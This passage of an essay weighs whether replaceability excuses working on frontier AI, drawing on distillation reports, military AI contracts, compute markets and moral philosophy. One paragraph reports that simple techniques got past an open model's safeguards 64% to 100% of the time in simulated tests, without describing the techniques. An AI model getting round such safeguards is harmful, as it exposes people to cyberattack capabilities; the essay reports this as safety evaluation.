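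All of this assumes that the follower would have kept to the same schedule if the leader had never built its model, which is doubtful if the follower learned from the leader. One way to do that is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, which allegedly used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 28.8 million of the exchanges to Alibaba and over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI. A third company, MiniMax, reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

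Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the companies gained. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own, and that benchmark scores can't distinguish those advances from the benefits of copying.

Suppose a leader releases a model in January and a follower matches it in May, so the measured lag is four months. But the follower relied on answers from the leader's model, and would have needed until the following January without them. If the leader had refrained, and no other company had been close, the world would have waited 12 months for such a model. That is the true replacement lag, and anyone who used the measured lag instead would overestimate s.

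Followers can depend on leaders without distilling their models, by reading their papers, hiring their staff, or seeing from a new product that an approach is worth trying. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, attributes Kimi K3 to Moonshot successfully scaling up known methods, and DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek moving quickly to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In the other direction, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

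Copying matters less when only one leader is deciding what to do, because followers can copy another leader. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, when a single company stopped, another American company would soon get to where it would have been. But if all the leading companies stopped together, the followers would have nobody at the frontier to copy. Lags that analysts measured while the leaders were advancing could then greatly understate how long everyone else would take to get there.

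One test for this dependence is whether followers fall further behind when leaders make copying harder. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have made copying harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result. Raschka's figures don't show this yet. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and its successor was only 64. Two releases from one company can't settle the question, though, especially since Moonshot may have collected its training data before the new restrictions.

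Raschka mentions another weakness of measured lags, which is that a lab may have had a model privately for some time before releasing it. A follower that takes four months to match a released model may therefore be more than four months behind in its research.

In 2026, Anthropic tested how useful a lag could be by restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It gave the model to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which anybody could download, also had strong abilities of this kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but none worked against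 the safeguarded Claude models.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in portraying its rival as careless and its own restraint as useful. Still, the case is a good example of a refusal that only caused a delay, and of people using that delay. It also shows that the someone-worse form of the argument requires more than a worse replacement. Zhipu's model was less safe, but if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview publicly in the spring, Zhipu could still have released GLM-5.3 in the autumn. Any number of companies can release models, unlike surgeons competing for a single hospital post. A company can claim credit for keeping out a worse competitor only if it has some reason to think its own release would do so.

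### Refusals

Two companies have publicly refused military work, and in both cases others were willing to do it. The first was Google, a subcontractor on Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage using AI. Several thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following March.

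The department soon found other contractors. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril, a defence start-up, had started work on Maven in 2018. By December 2019, Palantir, a data-analysis software company, had taken on work that Google had given up, according to Business Insider. Forbes reported in 2021 that Microsoft and Amazon had received Maven subcontracts worth about $50 million in total after Google quit.

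These companies did not adopt the restrictions Google set itself after the protests, when it promised not to develop AI for weapons. Google did not withdraw completely. According to an internal email quoted by The Intercept, another company would take over and use Google's ordinary cloud computing for some of the work. Maven later became far bigger than Google's part in it had been. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

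So s was probably close to 1 in the long run, with a lag of a few months to a year and a half. The public record does not show how good the replacements' early work was, or how much further the project would have got by 2020 with Google's engineers. Google also gave about nine months' notice, so the department could look for other suppliers while the contract was still running. A company that left immediately might have caused a longer gap.

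Maven's survival also doesn't show the full effect of Google's decision. Google kept its promise on weapons in its published principles until February 2025, and presumably turned down some other military work during those years. It is much harder to find out whether anyone else did that work, because contracts that a company never bids for seldom make the news.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 moved much faster. Anthropic was supplying Claude on classified networks, but it would not allow the military to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon said it would designate the company a supply chain risk.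 Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms a few days earlier.

A customer can sign a new supplier faster than it can switch to it. The Pentagon allowed up to six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that it expected the replacement to take some time, even though it was determined to switch and had several willing suppliers.

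It is less clear whether anyone supplied what Anthropic had refused to provide. OpenAI accepted the wording about lawful purposes, but said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Critics replied that the weapons clause applied only where law or policy already required human control. OpenAI strengthened the language on surveillance a few days later, after public criticism. If OpenAI's limits hold, the Pentagon replaced its supplier without getting everything it wanted; otherwise, it got what Anthropic had refused, with very little delay.

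Anthropic's refusal may also have influenced those terms. It had made the two restrictions famous, and Altman said before signing that OpenAI shared them. Without the dispute, OpenAI might have agreed to weaker limits or never had to explain them in public. This induced response would count in favour of refusing, but a calculation based only on how quickly a new supplier appeared would leave it out.

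Neither case is a good guide to what happens when an individual engineer turns down a job. The Pentagon is extremely rich and badly wanted a particular service, and several companies could provide something similar. A smaller customer, or one that needed a rarer skill, might have had to give up or wait much longer.

### Compute

A company that decides to train fewer or smaller models needs less compute (specialised chips and data centres). If a rival gets the compute that the company gives up, the decision may slow the company without slowing the field.

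The formula for jobs also works for chips, with the roles of supply and demand reversed. When one buyer drops out and the price falls slightly, other buyers take more chips and manufacturers make fewer, so

s = other buyers' demand elasticity / (other buyers' demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

In the short run manufacturers can't change their output much, so the supply elasticity is close to zero and s is close to 1. The same is true if there is a waiting list, because the next company on it gets its chips sooner. Over several years manufacturers can build fewer factories, and s falls.

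Microsoft's retreat from some expansion plans in early 2025 fits the short-run prediction. That March, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had abandoned data-centre projects with about two gigawatts of capacity in the United States and Europe. They said Google had taken over some of the capacity abroad and Meta some of it in the United States. Semafor reported the same month that Microsoft had passed up an option to buy about $12 billion of computing from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and that OpenAI had taken it instead.

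In both cases at least some of the capacity went to other companies that train frontier models. But Microsoft was making a commercial decision during a rush to build data centres, and neither report accounts for all the capacity Microsoft gave up. Some of it may have gone to companies that have nothing to do with frontier training, or to nobody. In a market with spare chips, the chips that a withdrawing company would have bought might go unsold.

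A company that pauses a training run has a different choice, since it usually keeps the chips it owns or rents. Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the company would spend the time and computing power on post-training, the stages that follow. If it did, its rivals would gain no chips, but some capabilities work would continue inside Anthropic. The company could instead use the chips for safety research or to serve customers. So anyone who says that a pause would hand compute to competitors should explain why the company would give up its chips.

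### The evidence compared

The table gives the value of s or the lag that each kind of evidence suggests. The values are not directly comparable because some concern a whole field and others a single supplier.

| Evidence | Implied s or lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of leading scientists | s of about 0.5 to 1, depending on how much the star wrote; about five years for outsiders to offset the collaborators' decline | Leaves out the star's own papers, and biology is much cheaper to enter than frontier AI |
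| AI pay and poaching | No clear value, though some researchers appear hard to replace | A huge budget makes even a small difference in skill worth millions |
| Simultaneous discovery | s of about 0.57, often with a lag of years | Relies on cases that historians noticed and on a very simple model |
| Races to publish | s close to 1, with a short lag | Includes only projects that two teams had nearly finished |
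| Gaps between AI models | About two to ten months, or s of about 0.83 to 0.17 over one year | Followers may have learned from the leaders they would have to replace |
| Google and Project Maven | s probably close to 1 in the long run; a lag of months to a year and a half | Nobody can observe how the project would have gone with Google |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | A new supplier within hours; up to six months to change over | The new supplier may not provide the uses that Anthropic refused |
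| Compute | s close to 1 in the short run for capacity a company gives up; no transfer to rivals if it keeps its chips | Few documented cases, all from a time of intense demand |

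## Whether you answer for a harm that would have happened anyway

Even if an engineer is right that the lab would immediately fill the job with someone who would do at least as much harm, it doesn't follow that taking the job is acceptable. A contract killer may know that the client has a second killer on call, but few people would think this makes the killing acceptable. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1970s, often using the example of a scientist who could work on chemical weapons.

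### George and Jim

The philosopher Bernard Williams described this scientist in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such research. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who would probably pursue the work with more zeal. He is helping George partly because this other candidate alarms him.

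This is the someone-worse form of the argument, with s at 1 and a quality gap in George's favour. Under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, George should accept because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly.

Williams pairs George with Jim, a traveller who arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 randomly chosen villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to release 19 of them if Jim shoots the other one himself. If Jim declines, the soldiers will kill all 20. The captives beg him to accept, and under utilitarianism he should.

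Williams doubts the utilitarian answer about George but thinks the one about Jim is probably right. He mainly objects that utilitarianism makes both answers obvious, because it has no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. On the utilitarian view, you are as responsible for a bad outcome you knowingly allow as for one you bring about, which Williams calls negative responsibility. This makes George's duty depend on the other chemist's character. Leaving his family's needs aside, George should refuse if the other man is lazy and accept if the other man is keen. Williams thinks it absurd to expect people to abandon the commitments at the centre of their lives whenever somebody else's plans change which action would have the best outcome. Integrity, for him, is roughly acting from those commitments.

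A utilitarian might reply that George is squeamish, and that his distaste counts for little beside the harm he could prevent. Williams answers that if George feels revulsion because he believes the work is wrong, the feeling expresses a moral judgment, and calling it squeamish doesn't show that the judgment is mistaken. An engineer who feels uneasy about a lab's offer should therefore work out why before dismissing the feeling.

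Williams admits that such examples restrict the alternatives and leave out how the person got into the situation. Both limitations matter in AI. George can only accept or refuse, whereas an engineer might also organise colleagues or campaign for regulation. Jim came upon the soldiers by accident, so a company that helped start an AI race can't claim to be in his position.

### Glover's weapons scientist

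Jonathan Glover gave a mostly consequentialist answer, one that judges acts by their outcomes, in the 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". Glover points out that the scientist's excuse would also cover working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber at Belsen, since somebody else will always be willing to do it. Most people don't take the excuse seriously in those cases, but Glover thinks it is hard to refute if only consequences matter.

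Glover first separates the replaceability argument from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to count. In his example, 100 armed bandits enter a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so the bandits believe that none of them has harmed anyone, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when a harm comes in degrees, anyone who adds an unnoticeable amount is responsible for a fraction of the total. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

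The same reasoning answers an AI researcher who claims to be only one of 6,000. Suppose that those 6,000 people together raise the chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people by one percentage point. That amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and an equal share is about 13,000. (An equal share is the right figure only if one more researcher adds as much risk as the average one does.)

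The principle doesn't answer the replaceability argument, though. If a bandit stays at home and another man takes the beans he would have taken, the villagers lose the same amount of food.

A common response is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover rejects this test because the answer depends on how you describe the act. "What if every scientist worked on weapons?" leaves out the scientist's defense, which is that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. A fairer question is what would happen if every scientist in that position took the job, and it gives the same answer as looking at the single act. A version of the test that ignores what others will do can be dangerous, because it might require a country to disarm when its enemies won't.

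Glover relies instead on side effects. The scientist might do useful research elsewhere, while the next candidate probably wouldn't have chosen a job for its usefulness. Refusing on principle may make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and working as slowly as possible can harm the scientist, because constant deception is hard to confine to one part of a life and self-disgust can wear away the self-respect that moral behaviour needs. Anyone who plans to imitate Schindler inside a frontier lab could face the same problems.

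These considerations won't always be enough. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

Some people would still refuse, on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that refusing on this principle usually harms other people. He also thinks we confuse judging people with judging what they do. If Jim simply can't bring himself to shoot, he has a good trait that has too much power over him, but if he explains that he must preserve his integrity even though 19 more people will die, he is being self-absorbed.

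This criticism works only if causing a death is no worse than knowingly allowing one. Glover doubts that it is worse, but people who refuse George's job usually believe it is, so Glover's argument is unlikely to persuade them.

### Ten developers

Suppose ten companies can each build the same dangerous AI system, and each says it may as well go ahead because the others would build it anyway. All ten may be right, since the system will exist if even one company builds it, but they could prevent that if they all stopped.

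Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, discussed a smaller case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two men shoot the same victim at the same moment. Neither man shortens the victim's life, because the other's shot alone would have killed him. Parfit argued that it is a mistake here to consider only the effects of each act by itself, and that the men act wrongly because together they kill the victim.

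Many people would give the same reply to the ten developers, but Parfit later withdrew it. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft from 1988, he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He still thought that the two men together act wrongly, since together they could have spared the victim. But it doesn't follow that each man acts wrongly, just as a group can be strong even if each member is weak. A group's decisions are just the decisions of its members, and each member has to decide based on what the others are likely to do. So even if ten developers could jointly prevent a disaster, that doesn't by itself show that any one of them is wrong to build.

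Parfit thinks that a gunman is often still at fault for something when a second gunman would have killed the victim anyway. If he had no idea that anyone else would fire, he has attempted murder. If the two men agreed in advance to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because the death wasn't yet certain and neither would have fired without the other's promise. The case is harder if each man was certain, without any agreement, that the other would shoot. Parfit says we then have to ask why they fired.

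AI developers are seldom in that last position. Each builds partly because the others do, and a company that calls the race unstoppable gives its rivals a reason to keep going. The effect can be similar to that of an agreement. If so, a developer may have acted wrongly earlier, for example by entering the race or dismissing a proposal to halt it, even if stopping alone would now achieve nothing.

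What one developer should do now depends on which form of the argument applies. The table gives an invented risk of catastrophe for each.

| | All ten build | One careful developer stops | All ten stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-difference form | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Someone-worse form | 10% | 11% | 0% |

In the no-difference form, stopping can't raise the risk, and it removes the risk if the other nine also stop. Parfit concludes that in such cases a consequentialist should stop if there is any chance that enough others will. His conclusion assumes that whoever stops loses nothing by it. A company would lose profits, but a small chance of preventing a catastrophe may well be worth more than the profits.

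In the someone-worse form of the argument, a developer that stops alone makes things worse. Suppose that the other nine developers will either all stop or all continue, and that a careful developer building alone would still create a 10% risk. If the careful developer builds, the risk is 10% either way. If it stops, the risk is zero if the others also stop and 11% if they continue. Stopping is better only if the chance that the others will stop is greater than one in 11, or about 9%.

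A developer can avoid this gamble by offering to stop if the others do. The developer gives up little unless they accept, and the offer makes sense in both forms. A company that builds only because its rivals would has good reason to make the offer. If it opposes a joint halt even when inspectors could verify one, its rivals' behaviour can't be its only reason for building.

### MacAskill's replies to two objections

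Some people object to a harmful job because of what it does to the victims, even if the salary pays for a great deal of good. MacAskill compares this objection to the well-known case of a surgeon who kills one patient to give organs to five others, which nearly everyone thinks is wrong. He describes two conditions under which a morally controversial job differs from the surgeon's case.

The first is that nobody is worse off. MacAskill thinks this is true of Sophie's petrochemical job. He says the people most threatened by climate change would all ask her to take it if they were well informed, because they might benefit from her donations. He compares her to Jim, whose victim would have died anyway.

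This reply works only if s is at or above the break-even point. Below that point, an engineer who joins a frontier lab increases the total harm, and the people at risk would have no reason to ask the engineer to join.

The second condition is that the harm is a foreseen side effect rather than something the worker intends. MacAskill's example is a trader who gives away her profits from speculating on wheat, which can make food prices less stable for the poor. Her replacement would make different trades, so different people would suffer. If she does less harm overall than her replacement would, MacAskill compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much or more, he compares her to a pilot who bombs an ammunition factory knowing that some civilians will die. In that case the benefit has to be much greater than the harm, so saving 101 civilians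 would not justify killing 100.

Most capabilities work meets the second condition, since hardly anyone at a lab intends a catastrophe. But like the pilot, an engineer who adds to the total risk needs a large benefit to justify doing so.

The replies are less convincing for someone who causes harm directly. Suppose a hit man kills less painfully than his replacement would and gives his fee to charity. His victim is no worse off and other people benefit, so he seems to satisfy the first condition. MacAskill still refuses to defend contract killing and other careers he calls reprehensible. He says a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do such work, that it would discredit philanthropy, and that the non-consequentialist reasons against it are much stronger. But if the hit man satisfies the first condition, reasons based on harm were not supposed to apply to him.

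The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* argues that replaceability alone sets no limit on what a person may do. People who think they are good commit terrible crimes, and the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses and schools. In a comment below the essay, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposes that replaceability can matter when a job contributes to harm indirectly, but not when the work itself grossly violates someone's rights.

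The essay replies with a case in which ten hit men each give their victim a dose of poison that is harmless by itself but fatal combined with the others. All ten still seem to be doing something reprehensible. If it takes all ten doses to kill the victim, any one of the killers could save him by holding back. If an eleventh killer gave him a dose too, none of them could save him by holding back alone, but it would be strange if hiring one more killer made the others innocent.

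Chappell's limit is still useful in clear cases. A programmer who writes software for criminals to shut down a hospital violates the patients' rights, even if another programmer is ready to write it. A researcher who makes models generally more capable contributes to harm only through many later decisions by other people. An engineer who removes a model's safeguards for a customer who obviously plans to misuse it is much closer to the programmer than to the researcher.

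Jim's case is harder to classify because he kills someone directly, and many people think he should. It differs from the hit man's because the captives beg Jim to shoot, and shooting one of them is the only way to save the rest. The hit man's victim made no such request, and the hit man could have earned money for charity some other way.

In reply to the integrity objection, MacAskill grants that George has a strong reason to refuse, but argues that many people choosing a career have no deep commitment against the work on offer, and that others may misunderstand their own commitments. If a climate campaigner hates oil companies because she cares about the climate, but could do more for it by working for one, MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to revise her attitude to the job. His example is Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to support Karl Marx. MacAskill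 considers this a sign of greater integrity than refusing would have been.

But this reply also undermines George's reason. If George opposes chemical weapons because of the suffering they cause, he can reduce that suffering by taking the job and slowing the research. Integrity gives him a separate reason to refuse only if he is committed to not making such weapons himself, whatever others do. Similarly, an engineer who only wants the risk of an AI catastrophe to be as low as possible has no reason of integrity to refuse a job that lowers it.

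### How people assign responsibility

In everyday judgments, people hold replaceable contributors only modestly less responsible. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) describes a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. If one of them had been unable to help, another villager with the same trade might have stepped in. Half the participants rated how responsible each craftsperson was for the ship, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other half judged gears in a machine.

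Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that responsibility would fall as the chance of finding a replacement rose. If there are n possible replacements, and each is available with probability p, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is 0.5, the chance is 0.5 with one replacement, 0.75 with two and 0.875 with three, so each additional replacement raises it by less. The formula also applies to the ten developers if they decide independently. If each of the other nine has a 50% chance of building, the chance that at least one does is 99.8%.

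The first experiment had 100 participants and varied the number of replacements from zero to three. Ratings fell as the number rose, and the first replacement made the biggest difference. According to the model Wu and Gerstenberg fitted to the results, an irreplaceable craftsperson would score about 88 and one certain to be replaced about 60. The second experiment, with another 100 people, also varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson with four readily available replacements averaged 63, compared with 70 if all four were probably too busy.

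In the third experiment, 100 Stanford students also learned how available the contributors themselves had been. Replaceability again lowered the responsibility ratings. The students rated reliable gears more responsible than brittle ones, but a person's own availability had no clear effect.

So even a craftsperson the village could easily have replaced kept most of the responsibility. Some participants made no allowance for replacements. In the first experiment, a model that ignored replacements was the better fit for 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople.

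The ship was always built and the machine always worked, so these ratings are closer to credit than to blame. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to reduce blame too, but they didn't test this themselves. They cite an experiment in which people felt less responsible for killing a mouse if others could have taken their place. Participants also judged gears much as they judged people, which suggests that they were thinking more about causes than about morality. Even if people do blame replaceable wrongdoers less, they may be wrong to do so.

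### What three moral views can accept

A consequentialist can accept George's job, or an engineer's job at a frontier lab, if the calculation favours it after counting Glover's side effects and the person's other options. Causing the harm yourself does not count as an extra reason against the job. But an engineer who assumes without evidence that s is 1 can still be blameworthy, even if the assumption turns out to be true, because on Parfit's account we should judge people by what they had reason to believe when they acted.

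Someone who believes in duties against doing harm gives extra weight to harm they cause themselves. Suppose that it counts w times as much as harm they fail to prevent. Taking the job is then justified only if s is greater than

w × Hm/Hr

For the engineer who would do 8 units of harm where a replacement would do 10, the required probability of replacement reaches 1 when w is 1.25. Above that, taking the job isn't justified even if a replacement is certain. Jim would kill one person instead of letting 20 die, so he could still shoot at any w below 20. People with this view can therefore accept a replaceability argument when the alternative is much more harm, but not when it is only slightly more. They may also use a lower w for side effects than for harm they intend.

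For some jobs, they may think no gap is large enough. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi counts developing ever more lethal biological weapons among jobs that are wrong in themselves, which would rule out work like George's.

Someone who believes in shared responsibility can accept that all ten developers are telling the truth, and that one of them might make things worse by stopping alone, but still hold that each owes something towards a joint solution. Cholbi argues that improving the world is a collective obligation, and that your share is what you would have to do if everyone did their part. Your share doesn't grow when other people neglect theirs, so an engineer has no duty to take a job they would hate just to keep out somebody worse. It doesn't disappear either, so a developer whose rivals won't stop should still offer to stop with them and support the inspections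 that would make the offer credible.

Having nine rivals doesn't reduce a developer's blame to a tenth either. Parfit rejected the idea that groups act wrongly in some way that makes each member guilty, but he still wrote that there is no fixed quantity of blame to share out. He thought each of his two gunmen deserves more than half the blame a lone murderer would.

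## Deciding whether to join, stay at or leave a frontier lab

An engineer who turns down a frontier lab will take some other job, which somebody else might also have done. The decision therefore means comparing two jobs, including who would likely fill each one otherwise, and the result depends heavily on the kind of work the lab offers.

### Capabilities, safety and policy roles

In advice last substantially updated in August 2024, 80,000 Hours says it thinks the vast majority of jobs at frontier labs mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress towards AI that could transform society. These include jobs in sales, fundraising and personnel, as well as research on more powerful models. It recommends avoiding these jobs unless you trust the company's leaders enough to be enthusiastic about helping them. But it thinks some jobs in safety research, policy and information security (which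 protects models from theft) are probably among the most valuable anyone could do.

Even when the replaceability argument is sound, it gives only a weak reason to take a capabilities job. The engineer from earlier would do 8 units of harm, and the next candidate would do 10. If the lab is certain to hire that candidate otherwise, taking the job prevents 2 units of harm, so any outside job that does more than 2 units of good is better.

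Some people plan to take a capabilities job to gain experience, then move into safety. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule this out, but it is wary because the same reasoning can justify unethical acts, and it suggests trying hard to get the experience elsewhere. It also thinks that fine-tuning existing models speeds up the field less than training larger ones. It made that comparison before companies began producing reasoning models largely through post-training, so the comparison is a weak reason to consider a post-training job harmless.

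Safety jobs are often hard to fill. According to 80,000 Hours, they can require years of experience and a thorough understanding of both the risks and the technology, which suggests a lower s. The quality gap may be small, though, because the next candidate probably worries about safety too. You can also lower s by working on your own ideas, since, as *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out, colleagues who share your goals may still not have them. A researcher who starts a project nobody else would have thought of is harder to replace than one with the same job title who joins an existing project.

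In policy jobs the quality gap can be large, because people with different views would write different safety rules and lobby for different laws. Suppose you would do 6 units of good, while your replacement would fight every regulation and do 2 units of harm. If s is 0.7, taking the job is worth 6 + (0.7 × 2) = 7.4 units. Here a higher substitution rate strengthens the case for taking the job, because it makes the harmful replacement more likely.

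But this assumes the company acts on what its policy staff recommend. If it would follow either of you only a quarter of the time, the job is worth less than 2 units. 80,000 Hours also warns of a conflict of interest, since these staff help shape the rules that will govern their employer. It advises against taking a job mainly to influence a lab's culture.

The work can also change after you apply. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles. Anyone who accepts should redo the calculation, since the low s and the safety benefits applied to the first job.

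### A worked decision

Suppose a safety researcher has an offer from a lab, where they would do 10 units of safety work and add 3 units of acceleration, meaning harm from bringing dangerous systems closer. The next candidate would do 8 units of safety work and add the same acceleration. The researcher could instead work for an independent research group, which would be worth 5 units after allowing for whoever else might have done that job.

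If s is 0.7, the expected loss of the replacement's work takes 5.6 units off the safety benefit and 2.1 off the acceleration. The lab job is then worth

(10 − 5.6) − (3 − 2.1) = 3.5

and the outside job is better. If s is 0.3, the lab job is worth

(10 − 2.4) − (3 − 0.9) = 5.5

and the researcher should take it. In general it is worth 7 − 5s, so the two jobs are equally good when s is 0.4.

A high s strengthens the case for taking the job in the break-even formula for harmful work, but weakens it here because the replacement would also do more good than harm. A researcher who uses a high s to excuse the acceleration gives up even more of the credit for the safety work.

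The table shows how the answer changes with the other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Lab job at s = 0.3 | Lab job at s = 0.7 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, with an outside job worth 5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | Depends on s |
| The replacement would do only 5 units of safety work | 6.4 | 5.6 | Lab at both rates |
| Both candidates would add 6 units of acceleration | 3.4 | 2.6 | Outside job at both rates |
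| The outside job is worth only 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | Lab at both rates |

So the scarcity of people like the researcher, and the researcher's other options, can matter more than a slight advantage over the next candidate. Todd's range for s in an ordinary job market, 0.2 to 0.8, includes values above and below 0.4, so it can't settle the case. The researcher would have to ask the lab how long the post has been open, how many candidates met its standard, and what the team would do if nobody accepted.

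The outside job needs the same scrutiny. If its 5 units were a naive count, and there was an even chance that somebody equally good would otherwise do it, it would be worth only 2.5. The lab job would then be better at any s below 0.9. But many outside jobs are hard to fill because they pay less. 80,000 Hours says this makes it harder for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute to recruit. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* suggests that a machine-learning expert willing to work for a government or a small charity can probably find a job that would have stayed empty.

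80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. Ignoring it is reasonable when comparing two jobs that are about equally easy to fill and whose replacements would do similar work, because replaceability then reduces the value of both jobs by the same proportion. Ignoring it is a mistake when one job has dozens of good applicants and the other has none.

The answer may also change after a few years in the job. Experienced employees are harder to replace because they know the company's systems and have projects that rely on them personally. Someone might be right to decline an offer when s is 0.7, but also right to stay three years after accepting it if s has fallen to 0.3. However, 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should because companies reward them financially for staying ("golden handcuffs"). It recommends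 keeping enough savings, and enough friends outside the company, to be able to quit.

### The case for staying

The most widely accepted reason for working inside a lab is access. 80,000 Hours says labs offer stronger models, more computing power, better experimental tools and more information. A researcher who can study a model months before its release may find a problem that nobody outside could have found in time.

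Access is useful only if the company provides it and lets people use what they learn. Several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, left in spring 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, they cited a lack of support, reportedly because the team had not received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had publicly promised. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* adds that an employee who makes an important safety discovery may be bound by an agreement not to take it outside the company.

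According to the same essay, one more safety researcher at a lab is unlikely to improve the odds substantially. That may be true, but it counts against the lab job only if the person could contribute more elsewhere, and one more researcher at a nonprofit might not improve the odds much either.

A second reason is influence over decisions. In 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy setting out the precautions it would take as its models became more dangerous. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies within a year. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that a frontier company can develop cheap, practical safety measures that other companies might adopt. If they do, the person who developed the measure has improved safety beyond their own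 company. Karnofsky has a personal stake, since he is married to Anthropic's president.

Some people join despite thinking that no company should be doing this work. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith put the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits. Carlsmith also wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race. The case for taking the job rests on the good this particular role might do, not on the race being unstoppable. That good depends on the character work affecting how the model behaves and on the company continuing to allow it.

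Employees can also press for change together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. Their signatures showed that many of the people building these systems wanted a way to slow down, which the same statement from outsiders would not have shown.

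A company can take this influence away, however. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had coined the term "pacing" that the statement popularised. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that staff had been free to disagree openly and encouraged to consult outside experts. They now fear that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their account, and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. Still, anyone who stays in order to be heard should consider how long the company will keep listening, and whether they would say the same things if they could lose their job for it.

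The last reason for staying is that somebody worse might take the job. Benton reports this worry among safety researchers. It is strongest for people who decide when a model is safe enough to release, since a less careful successor could decide very differently. It is weaker for a safety researcher whose likely successor is another safety researcher.

Sometimes the company doesn't replace a researcher who leaves. After the departures in 2024, OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team. In the worked example, this would put s at zero and raise the value of staying to 7 units, well above that of the outside job. But suppose the researcher, without the promised computing power, could do only 5 units of safety work instead of 10. Staying would then be worth 2 units, and leaving would be right even though nobody would take over.

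### The case for leaving

In October 2026 Bengio published an open letter asking people who truly prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. But Bengio does not condemn those who stay, and grants that they have real reasons, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. Bengio also admits to years of motivated reasoning about the risks of deep learning.

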